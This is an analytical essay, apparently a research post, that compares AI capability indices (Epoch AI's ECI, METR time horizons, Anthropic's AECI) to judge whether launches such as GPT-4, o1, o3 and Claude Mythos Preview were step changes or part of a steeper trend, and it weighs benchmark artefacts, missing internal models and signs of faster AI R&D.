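Epoch AI fitted its trend line to records up to June 2026, so later models are a fairer test of it. At first, they fell short of the trend. In July, Claude Opus 5 came closest to the record with a score of 161.6, about 2 points below the trend for that date. By 1 September, Fable 5 still held the record and the industry was about ten weeks behind the trend.

GPT-6 Astra then brought the record back to the trend. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis published its results for the model on 9 September, when the trend value was 165.5. Epoch AI may have shifted the scale slightly, because Lee puts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 and its score on 1 September was 161.1. If the shift also raised Astra's score by about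 a point, Astra was slightly below the trend. Either way, it was about two weeks off the trend.

Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, saw the same launch as a leap. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, he calls the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance", citing its ability to navigate unfamiliar environments and how efficiently it learns to do so. Companies choose favourable quotations for launches, but Kamradt could well be right about those abilities. An index that combines dozens of benchmarks will change little if a model improves sharply on only a few of them.

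Astra didn't set a record on Artificial Analysis's index. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that it scored 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Fable 5.1, at about 40% of the cost per task. That lower cost matters a great deal to customers, but neither index measures it.

There is less evidence on the later autumn models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes those two models as the leaders on Epoch AI's index, but their ranking alone isn't enough to tell whether they kept to the trend. In mid-November, a model needed a score of about 168 to be on trend, and anything from 164.5 to 174 would have been inside the 90% band. A model with 167 points would have taken first place from GPT-6 Astra while being almost four weeks behind the trend.

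The comparison for Gemini 4 comes from a different benchmark, GDPx. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested new models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and considered Gemini 4 Neon a big improvement for Google but overrated. GDPx only came out in November 2026, so it has no earlier trend to measure a step against.

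### What METR's series adds

METR's time horizon has also grown fast and fairly regularly, but the trend depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR revised its task suite and measured many of the same models again, as reported in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The table gives the time horizon's doubling time in days.

| Models included | Original suite (170 tasks) | Revised suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
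| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other two rows, progress looks considerably faster with the new tasks, even though the models were the same.

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer ones rose, which made the trend line steeper. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR also changed its testing software, but found this had little effect. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same models.

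Results for single launches are even more sensitive to the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5. On METR's original tasks, its time horizon was slightly more than double GPT-5's, about a week ahead of the growth trend since 2024. On the revised tasks, it was only 1.5 times as long, which put it eight weeks behind the trend. (Both comparisons with the trend are calculated from METR's estimates.) This difference of two months is larger than any gap between a record model and Epoch AI's trend line.

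A METR researcher writes in an essay on the limits of time-horizon measurements that the slope of the trend is more certain than any one model's time horizon. The data cover such a wide range that the slope would hardly change if GPT-2's time horizon were 3 seconds instead of half a second. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the last. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% lead equals about three weeks of progress, roughly the same as the average miss on Epoch AI's index.

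The essay also notes that if METR's estimates of human time for its longest tasks were consistently too high or too low, the slope could misstate how much progress accelerated in 2025. METR's later changes to its method and tasks will probably alter these doubling times again.

### Problems with the scores

Epoch AI's scores also change. The table below shows the gains of three record models over earlier ones, calculated first from the scores Epoch AI published with its earlier study and then from those in the September 2026 update.

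| Gain | Earlier scores | September 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
| o3 to o3-pro | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| o3-pro to GPT-5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 3.7 | 2.8 |

All of these models were already public when Epoch AI calculated the earlier scores. Their apparent gains have since changed by about 1 to 1.5 points, more than the typical distance between a record and the trend. Even the order of models can change. Gemini 3 Pro was originally 2 points ahead of the standard version of GPT-5.2 but is now slightly behind.

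Whether a launch looks like a step change also depends heavily on the subject tested. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as its general index. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, 3 points behind Fable 5.1. Measured against the overall trend, Astra's mathematics score came nearly four months early and its software engineering score more than five weeks late. A fairer comparison would use a separate trend for each subject, since mathematics scores may have been ahead of the overall trend for some time.

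Both series lean towards mathematics and programming, where developers can easily train on similar problems. Epoch AI tries to limit the resulting bias by running its own tests and collecting independent results, rather than relying on the scores companies choose to publish. It accepts that some developers still optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. The METR researcher raises the same concern, pointing out that almost anything a computer can grade can also become training material.

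Outside those subjects, the levels can be very different. According to METR, time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but time horizons for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Hong tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. A jump on the index might therefore make little difference to someone who wants the model to do a job.

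The acceleration of 2024 may also come partly from the tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's series seem to confirm each other, but their agreement is weak evidence if both have a similar flaw. When the index began, about 5 index points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's revised figure for models since 2023.

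Benchmark designers want to tell the best current models apart. Once reasoning models arrived, this required harder problems with many steps, and scores on such problems climb steeply as models become more reliable at each step. The slopes in Epoch AI's formula should correct for this, but only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve and enough models have taken both old and new tests. The set of tests also keeps changing. In June and July 2026, Epoch AI added 22 benchmarks to those it tracks, at least seven of which contribute to the index.

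METR's series may have a similar flaw. Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes. METR originally estimated GPT-4's time horizon at about 5 minutes and o1's at 39 minutes, so frontier models crossed most of this stretch just when progress seemed to speed up.

WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with the same rules throughout, so its result fits this explanation. It fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well, and neither has been ruled out. The problem mainly affects the change of pace in 2024 and matters less for comparisons among the thirteen reasoning models, since all of them came after that change.

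### Models missing from the charts

The record on a chart of public models can rise only when a developer releases a model. On Epoch AI's index, it didn't change between 9 June and 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's later score shows that at least one developer had been making progress during that period, but not whether the gain came gradually or all at once.

Even a public model's score may not reflect the underlying model's capability. Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with additional safeguards, according to Artificial Analysis. When Fable 5 refuses a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted these substitute answers, and much lower when they treated refusals as failures. Fable 5 also lacks verified results from the ARC Prize Foundation, which declined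 to run those tests because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the foundation's secret questions.

Restricted releases can leave a bigger gap. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and selected partners were already using it. Epoch AI and METR both tested the model before its release. But Epoch AI's September data has no entry for it and lists GPT-5.5 Pro as the April record.

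One missing model could change the result. Suppose a restricted model had scored 162.5 in the second week of April, the same as Fable 5 scored in June. It would have been almost 3 points above the trend, or about eleven weeks early. That is nearly twice as far ahead as any model in the table, though still inside the 90% band. The public record would have caught up by the time Fable 5 came out, so the chart would not have shown a step. A model that a developer uses only internally would never appear on the chart.

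## Two past jumps: GPT-4 and the first reasoning models

The public trend lines begin with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and change around the time of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which it began releasing in September 2024. Both launches look like step changes. The central estimates put GPT-4 and o1 between eight and sixteen months ahead of earlier progress, depending on the baseline. But GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, and o1 for only fifteen weeks.

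### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams written for people and compared its scores with those of GPT-3.5, the model that then powered ChatGPT.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| LSAT, for law school admission (out of 180) | 149 | 163 |
| SAT Math (out of 800) | 590 | 700 |
| US biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 | 87 |
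| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 260 | 392 |

GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were large in law, biology and calculus. It did no better on three writing exams and slightly worse on one school mathematics contest. In programming contests, both models ranked in the bottom 5% of competitors.

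The bar exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, attracted the most attention. OpenAI placed GPT-4 around the 90th percentile of candidates and GPT-3.5 around the 10th. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* argues that the 90th percentile is right only for the February exam, when most candidates have already failed in July. Among first-time candidates, it puts GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile and GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd. Among candidates who passed, it puts GPT-4 slightly below the middle overall and at about the 15th percentile on the essays. These corrections lower GPT-4's standing considerably, but the gap between the two models among first-time candidates is still about 60 percentile points, compared with about 80 in OpenAI's figures.

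Percentiles also make the jump look more sudden than it was. The average first-time candidate scores about 288, and many score close to that, so a model that improves from 213 to 298 overtakes most of them near the end of that gain. There were also earlier signs of improvement. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, December 2022) reported that GPT-3.5 answered 50% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%, and that the right answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time. The paper predicted that a language model would soon pass that part of the exam, and GPT-4 did so three months later.

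The difference was smaller on everyday requests. OpenAI had raters compare both models' answers to 5,214 prompts from its users, and the raters preferred GPT-4's answer 70% of the time.

### How the baseline changes the jump

OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with other developers' best language models and with the best systems adapted to particular benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best rival language model | Best specialised system |
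|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 86.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 75.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0 | 48.1 | 26.2 | 65.8 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | 64.1 | 70.8 | 88.4 |

On HumanEval, GPT-4 was 41 points ahead of the best rival language model, 19 ahead of GPT-3.5, and only 1 ahead of a specialised system that ran on GPT-3.5. Developers could therefore already get much of the gain in programming by building extra software around the older model. On DROP, a specialised system still beat GPT-4. The GSM-8K comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because OpenAI included some of that benchmark's training questions in GPT-4's pretraining.

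The jump to GPT-4 is bigger but less sudden when measured from GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. GPT-4 came out nearly three years after GPT-3, so the increase averaged about fivefold a year, and GPT-3.5 came out in between. There was hardly any jump on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that people find easy, where GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4 scored 2%, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*.

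The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough estimate of how many months ahead of trend GPT-4 was. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130. The oldest version of GPT-3.5 in its current data scored 113. In an earlier study, Epoch AI estimated that progress before April 2024 averaged about 8 points a year. At that rate, a 13-point gain would take about 20 months. GPT-4 came out a year after March 2022, the date Epoch AI uses for GPT-3.5, so it was about eight months early. Measured from ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, it was about sixteen months early.

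These figures are fragile because the rate of 8 points a year includes GPT-4 itself and scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also lists a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that scored only 122. Using that score, GPT-4 would have been between one and ten months early.

### The year after GPT-4

OpenAI disclosed little about how it built GPT-4. Kahn (2023), writing in *Fortune* the day after the launch, interviewed several OpenAI researchers. Jakub Pachocki thought the model's larger size and additional training data partly explained its greater accuracy. Ryan Lowe said OpenAI had then spent about six months making the model safer and easier to use.

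The exam gains seem to have come from pretraining. OpenAI found that the base model did as well as the finished one on multiple-choice exam questions, so the gains existed before the six months of post-training.

An unusually large training run should produce a temporary lead, and GPT-4 roughly fits that pattern. The next record came 352 days later, when Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher. OpenAI's update, GPT-4 Turbo, had only equalled the original. By June 2024, fifteen months after GPT-4's launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had raised the record to 3.8 points above GPT-4's score, a gain of about 3 points a year. Progress may have been slow partly because developers had stopped making their models much larger. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes difficulties with that kind of scaling after GPT-4, and a shift towards using more computing power to run each model.

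The plateau is also less certain than it looks. Measured from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the record rose by 4.6 points in eight and a half months, which matches the trend rate of 6.4 points a year. OpenAI may have made the model slightly worse between March and June, or the March score may be a few points too high. If the score is too high, both the step and the plateau were smaller than they appear on the chart.

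### What o1 gained, and where

OpenAI's next jump came from reinforcement learning. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) compares o1 and an early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o, the company's best non-reasoning model at the time. The table gives results for a single attempt at each question, except on Codeforces, where each model could submit ten answers.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
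|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces (percentile of human competitors) | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond, expert science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA physics questions only | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA chemistry questions only | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| GPQA biology questions only | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

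OpenAI published all of these scores on 12 September 2024, but that day it released only o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. It released o1 to the public in December.

The improvement was uneven. In physics, o1 gained 33 points over GPT-4o, but in biology it gained less than 8. One of the largest gains was in programming contests, where GPT-4 had made almost no progress. MMLU rose by less than 3 points, though GPT-4o was already at 88% and had little room to improve. People comparing anonymous answers strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks that mainly involved language. The first reasoning model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was similarly good at mathematics but limited at writing and open-ended questions.

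### How far ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models rises by 6.4 points a year before rounding. It stood at 132.6 on the day OpenAI released o1-mini and 134.3 on the day it released o1. Dividing each model's lead by the yearly rate gives

$$\text{o1-mini: } \frac{136.6 - 132.6}{6.4} \approx 0.63 \text{ years}, \qquad \text{o1: } \frac{142.7 - 134.3}{6.4} \approx 1.31 \text{ years}$$

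o1-mini was about 4 points, or eight months, ahead of the trend, and o1 was 8.4 points, or sixteen months, ahead. The first launch on its own wasn't clearly unusual, because o1-mini scored about a point below 137.7, the top of Epoch AI's 90% band that day for the next non-reasoning record. When o1 came out, the top of the band was 139.2, and o1 scored well above it.

This result also depends on whether the trend line includes GPT-4. Without GPT-4, the line rises by almost 11 points a year, and o1-mini was 4.3 points above it and o1 was 7.5 points above it. Those leads are nearly the same in points as when GPT-4 is included, but they equal only about five and eight months of progress. The size of the jump on the index is fairly secure, but its size in months could be half the usual estimate.

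Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the jump by how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match the early reasoning models. On GPQA, MATH and a mock version of AIME, it would have needed roughly ten times as much. A GPT generation is about a hundredfold increase in compute, or two successive tenfold increases, so the jump was worth about half a generation.

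### Training or longer thinking

Reinforcement learning can improve a reasoning model over its base model in two ways. It may make the model better at solving problems in a given number of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), or it may let the model make good use of many more tokens before answering. OpenAI pays for the first improvement once, during training, but it pays for the extra tokens every time someone asks a question.

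OpenAI hasn't published enough data to separate o1's gains from training from its gains from longer thinking, so Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used Anthropic models instead. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. He drew a line showing how the reasoning model's score rose with the number of tokens, then measured how far below that line the older model scored at the number of tokens it used. He attributed that gap to training and the rest of the gain to longer thinking.

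| Benchmark | Gain from training | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI's researchers looked at the same two models and suggested that training and longer thinking contributed equally to the gain. They treated the gain with thinking switched off as the effect of training. But even in that mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out about twice as much reasoning as the older model, so some of that gain also came from longer thinking, which Ord's method corrects for.

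Any such split depends partly on how one attributes the gains, because the reasoning model learned through reinforcement learning to use up to 30 times as many tokens productively. Without that training, longer thinking would have helped much less. Someone who stole the weights would get both abilities, but would need a lot of computing power for the longer thinking.

OpenAI's own charts show that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with the computing power used for training and for each answer. Ord found that giving o1 100 times more computing power per answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, or about 5 points for each doubling of training. If OpenAI used computing power at a constant rate, a checkpoint from halfway through the run would have scored only about 5 points less than the final one. The improvement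 that reached the public as a large jump apparently happened gradually inside the company, at least on this test.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved less smoothly during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training it from the company's ordinary base model, with rewards only for correct final answers and the right format. Over 10,400 training steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its answers grew steadily longer. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and both the score and the length jumped. A sudden gain within a run can therefore come from raising a limit that had been holding the model back.

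### The two versions of o3

On 20 December 2024, three days after releasing o1, OpenAI previewed its successor, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called o3's results a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the released model did much worse than the previewed one on the same private set of puzzles.

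| Model and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% |
| o1-preview | 21% |
| Previewed o3, 6 attempts per puzzle | 76% |
| Previewed o3, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 88% |
| Released o3, low setting | 41% |
| Released o3, medium setting | 53% |

On ARC-AGI-1, the previewed o3 scored 55 points higher than o1-preview in its cheaper setting, while the released o3 scored at most 32 points higher. OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models. It had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which it didn't directly train the released model on. It had also adapted the released model for chat and other products, and gave it less computing power.

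That computing power was expensive. ARC Prize estimates that the preview cost $26 per puzzle with 6 attempts and $4,560 with 1,024, while a person would solve one for about $5. ARC Prize excluded the released model's highest setting, which might have narrowed the gap, from the comparison because it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, the low and medium settings both scored below 3%.

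The same thing happened on FrontierMath. In December, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could score over 25% with a lot of computing power, when no other model reached 2%. BusinessGhana reported that the released model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's test. The December figure also called for caution because OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

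Even after these reductions, o3 was a clear advance, and a version of it existed four months before the public could use it. Nobody scored that preview on the Epoch index. If it had matched the released model's 147, it would have been nearly 6 points above the reasoning trend in December, which is five months ahead and outside Epoch AI's 90% band. By April, the released model was only about five weeks ahead. The preview's results on puzzles and mathematics don't show whether it was equally strong in other areas.

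### How quickly rivals caught up

Epoch AI's scores also show when another developer first beat each of these models.

| OpenAI model | First rival with a higher score | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| o3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |

The figure for o3 exaggerates its lead. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days, a difference far smaller than the error in the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also come within a point of o1 after 69 days.

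DeepSeek followed especially quickly. It announced a preview called R1-Lite in November 2024, two months after o1-preview, and released the full R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for the December version of o1, so DeepSeek had matched OpenAI in mathematics 34 days after o1's release. R1 still trailed o1 in general capability, scoring 3 points lower on the broader Epoch index.

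The difference in cost probably explains why rivals matched o1 so much sooner than they matched GPT-4. Matching GPT-4 required a very large pretraining run. By Ord's rough estimate, the reinforcement learning for the first reasoning models added only about 1% to the cost of training. DeepSeek's simple reward system also suggests that, once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, a company with a strong base model didn't need much secret knowledge to follow o1.

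### A step or a steeper trend

If o1 was only a step, later models' lead over the old trend would stay constant, but if it also began a steeper trend, their lead would grow. The table extends both non-reasoning lines beyond February 2025 at the old rate and shows how many points ahead later records were.

| Model | Release date | Lead over Epoch AI's line | Lead over the line without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
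| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 11.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 12.9 | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 18.8 | 11.4 |

Measured against Epoch AI's line, the lead kept growing, so o1 was both a step and the start of a steeper trend. Against the other line, the lead stayed between about 6 and 8 points after o1 until November 2025, as it would after a simple step, and only later began to grow. The true old rate was probably between the rates of the two lines, but both show a step of 7 or 8 points by December 2024. The evidence that the slope changed immediately is weaker, although by mid-2026 the lead had grown on either line.

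There is also a plausible reason for the slope to change. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and Ord thinks GPT-5's results are consistent with another tenfold increase. These increases were cheap at first because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. But Ord calculates that a tenfold increase improves a model only about as much as letting it think three times as long. In November 2025, he expected more reinforcement learning to produce one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the cost became prohibitive. The record was still close to the 14-point trend in September 2026, so if reinforcement learning had begun to yield less by then, other improvements had compensated.

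## Developers' own measurements: Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 4

Epoch AI's general index has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. Anthropic did its own scoring and found the model about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend. Anthropic's later models have extended that lead, so Mythos Preview looks like a step followed by faster progress. But most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and the case for faster progress depends largely on models that the public can't test.

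### How Anthropic scored the model

The AECI first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic fitted Epoch AI's formula to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and to hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have been tested on both the public and the private benchmarks, so the two sets of data are only weakly linked. AECI and ECI scores are therefore not directly comparable, even though they use the same formula.

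For the trend, Anthropic used each model's score at its best setting and dropped any model that didn't beat the company's previous best. That left only eight models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic then fitted a line with one bend, placing the bend at each of the three preceding models in turn. The slope after the bend was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it.

Anthropic checked whether progress had sped up because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. If the trend had stayed straight, Anthropic could have ruled out such an acceleration. Because the trend bent upward, Anthropic had to look for the cause.

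The index was least reliable for Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic most needed it to measure, because most of the benchmarks were too easy. A benchmark distinguishes best between models that get about half of it right. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic used, in every attempt, so a much better model would have scored the same. Anthropic's error bars come from refitting the index 100 times on random samples of the benchmarks, so they don't account for any bias that most of the benchmarks share. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

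Anthropic tried removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a bend at first. It still found an upward bend at Mythos Preview, but the bend's size varied significantly.

Results on individual research tasks were uneven too. When asked to speed up the training of a language model, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved an average 17-fold speed-up, Opus 4.6 achieved 34-fold and Mythos Preview 52-fold. Mythos Preview's proportional gain was therefore smaller than Opus 4.6's. On a compiler-writing task, the three models passed 69%, 66% and 77% of the complex tests, so progress paused with Opus 4.6 and resumed with Mythos Preview.

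### Why the ratio varies so much

With the bend at Opus 4.6, Anthropic's line rises by 15.7 points a year before the bend and 67.4 after it, a ratio of 4.3. With the bend one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the same scores give rates of 15.5 and 28.8, a ratio of 1.86.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that every earlier model lies exactly on a line rising *r* points a year, and that Mythos Preview is *L* points above that line, *T* years after the bend. The second part of the line has to gain those *L* extra points in time *T*, so

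$$\text{ratio} = \frac{r + L/T}{r} = 1 + \frac{L}{rT}$$

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it estimated *r* at 13.6 points a year and *L* at 5.8 points. Placing the bend at the release of Opus 4.6, 61 days before Mythos Preview, gives a ratio of 3.6. Placing it at the release of Opus 4.5, 134 days before Mythos Preview, gives 2.2. If the bend were a year before Mythos Preview, the ratio would be 1.4. Anthropic's figure for the Opus 4.5 case is lower than 2.2, mainly because Opus 4.6 was close to the old line, which lowers the part of the line after the bend.

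Small changes to the last data point also affect the ratio. In the 61-day case, a score 2 points lower would reduce the ratio from 3.6 to 2.7. If Anthropic had announced the same model 30 days later, the ratio would have been 2.4.

The lead over the old line is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on where the bend is placed. The lead is 5.8 points, or about five months of progress at 13.6 points a year. But with only one model after the bend, Anthropic said it didn't know whether the new slope would continue.

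### A research advance or a larger model

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without much help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate publicly, because it wants to keep the details secret, though it gave external reviewers more information.

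Anthropic's other arguments also concern whether AI caused the gain. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, and Anthropic calculated that the model less than doubled overall progress. When staff reported that the model had made a major discovery on its own, Anthropic followed up and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. Mythos Preview also couldn't have sped up its own development, so any help from AI would have come from earlier models.

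The model's size may also have mattered. Mythos Preview was in a new class above Opus and had a larger base model. Nine days after announcing it, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead of it. A training method that works at every size should have helped Opus 4.7 too, unless it arrived too late. This suggests that Mythos Preview's gain came from its size, or from a method that works best in large models.

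The training run was not necessarily enormous. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the company's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training. His statement covered models that had advanced the frontier, but he said "most," so Mythos Preview could be an exception.

### Whether the lead lasted

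Mythos Preview was still Anthropic's best model, so Opus 4.7's return to the earlier trend doesn't show that the lead had disappeared. The next test came in June with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model that Anthropic described as advancing its frontier. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September system card, reports that their successors' AECI score was on the "Mythos-era trend".

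In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures for the company's models since 2023, including three internal models it hadn't released, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table uses the values that 机器之心 reported. The "old line" in the fourth column starts at Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rises by 15.5 points a year, Anthropic's earlier rate. The leads are calculated from this line, assuming a mid-month date for the internal models.

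| Model | Date | AECI | Lead over old line | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 0 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 140.5 | 0 | 0.279 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 169.9 | 9 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 174.6 | 11 | 0.248 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 179.4 | 12 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | Aug 2026 | 175.8 | 12 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | Sep 2026 | 181.8 | 17 | 0.231 |
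| Internal model | Nov 2026 | 186.3 | 19 | 0.225 |

Among the public models, the lead grew by 3 points between June and November, whereas it would have stayed constant after a simple step. Their scores rose at about 23 points a year over those five months, one and a half times the old rate. This is modest evidence of a trend break, because an error of 2 points in the gain would change the rate by about 5 points a year. Anthropic may also have recalibrated the index since April, so the 9-point lead in June isn't directly comparable with the 5.8 points it gave for Mythos Preview.

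Scores rose faster among the internal models, but the table exaggerates the difference because it dates public models by their release and internal ones while they are still unreleased. From Fable 5's launch to the November internal model, scores rose 16.4 points in a little over five months, or almost 40 points a year. If Fable 5 already existed two months before its launch, the rate was about 28 points a year.

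The improvement also reached the smaller class. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 177.4, ahead of Fable 5.1, a larger-class model newer than Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Opus 4.7 had lagged well behind Mythos Preview.

METR studied the same question with more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using interviews and internal data on training, computing power and benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave a ratio of 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its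 models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR's October date comes six months before Mythos Preview, but a jump in April could have shifted the apparent bend earlier, as may have happened with Epoch AI's bend in 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are compatible with a single step at Mythos, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Another blogger, dprkay, combined the two explanations in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits METR's data well. On that reading, both the step and the acceleration are real, but the acceleration is smaller than METR's main estimate.

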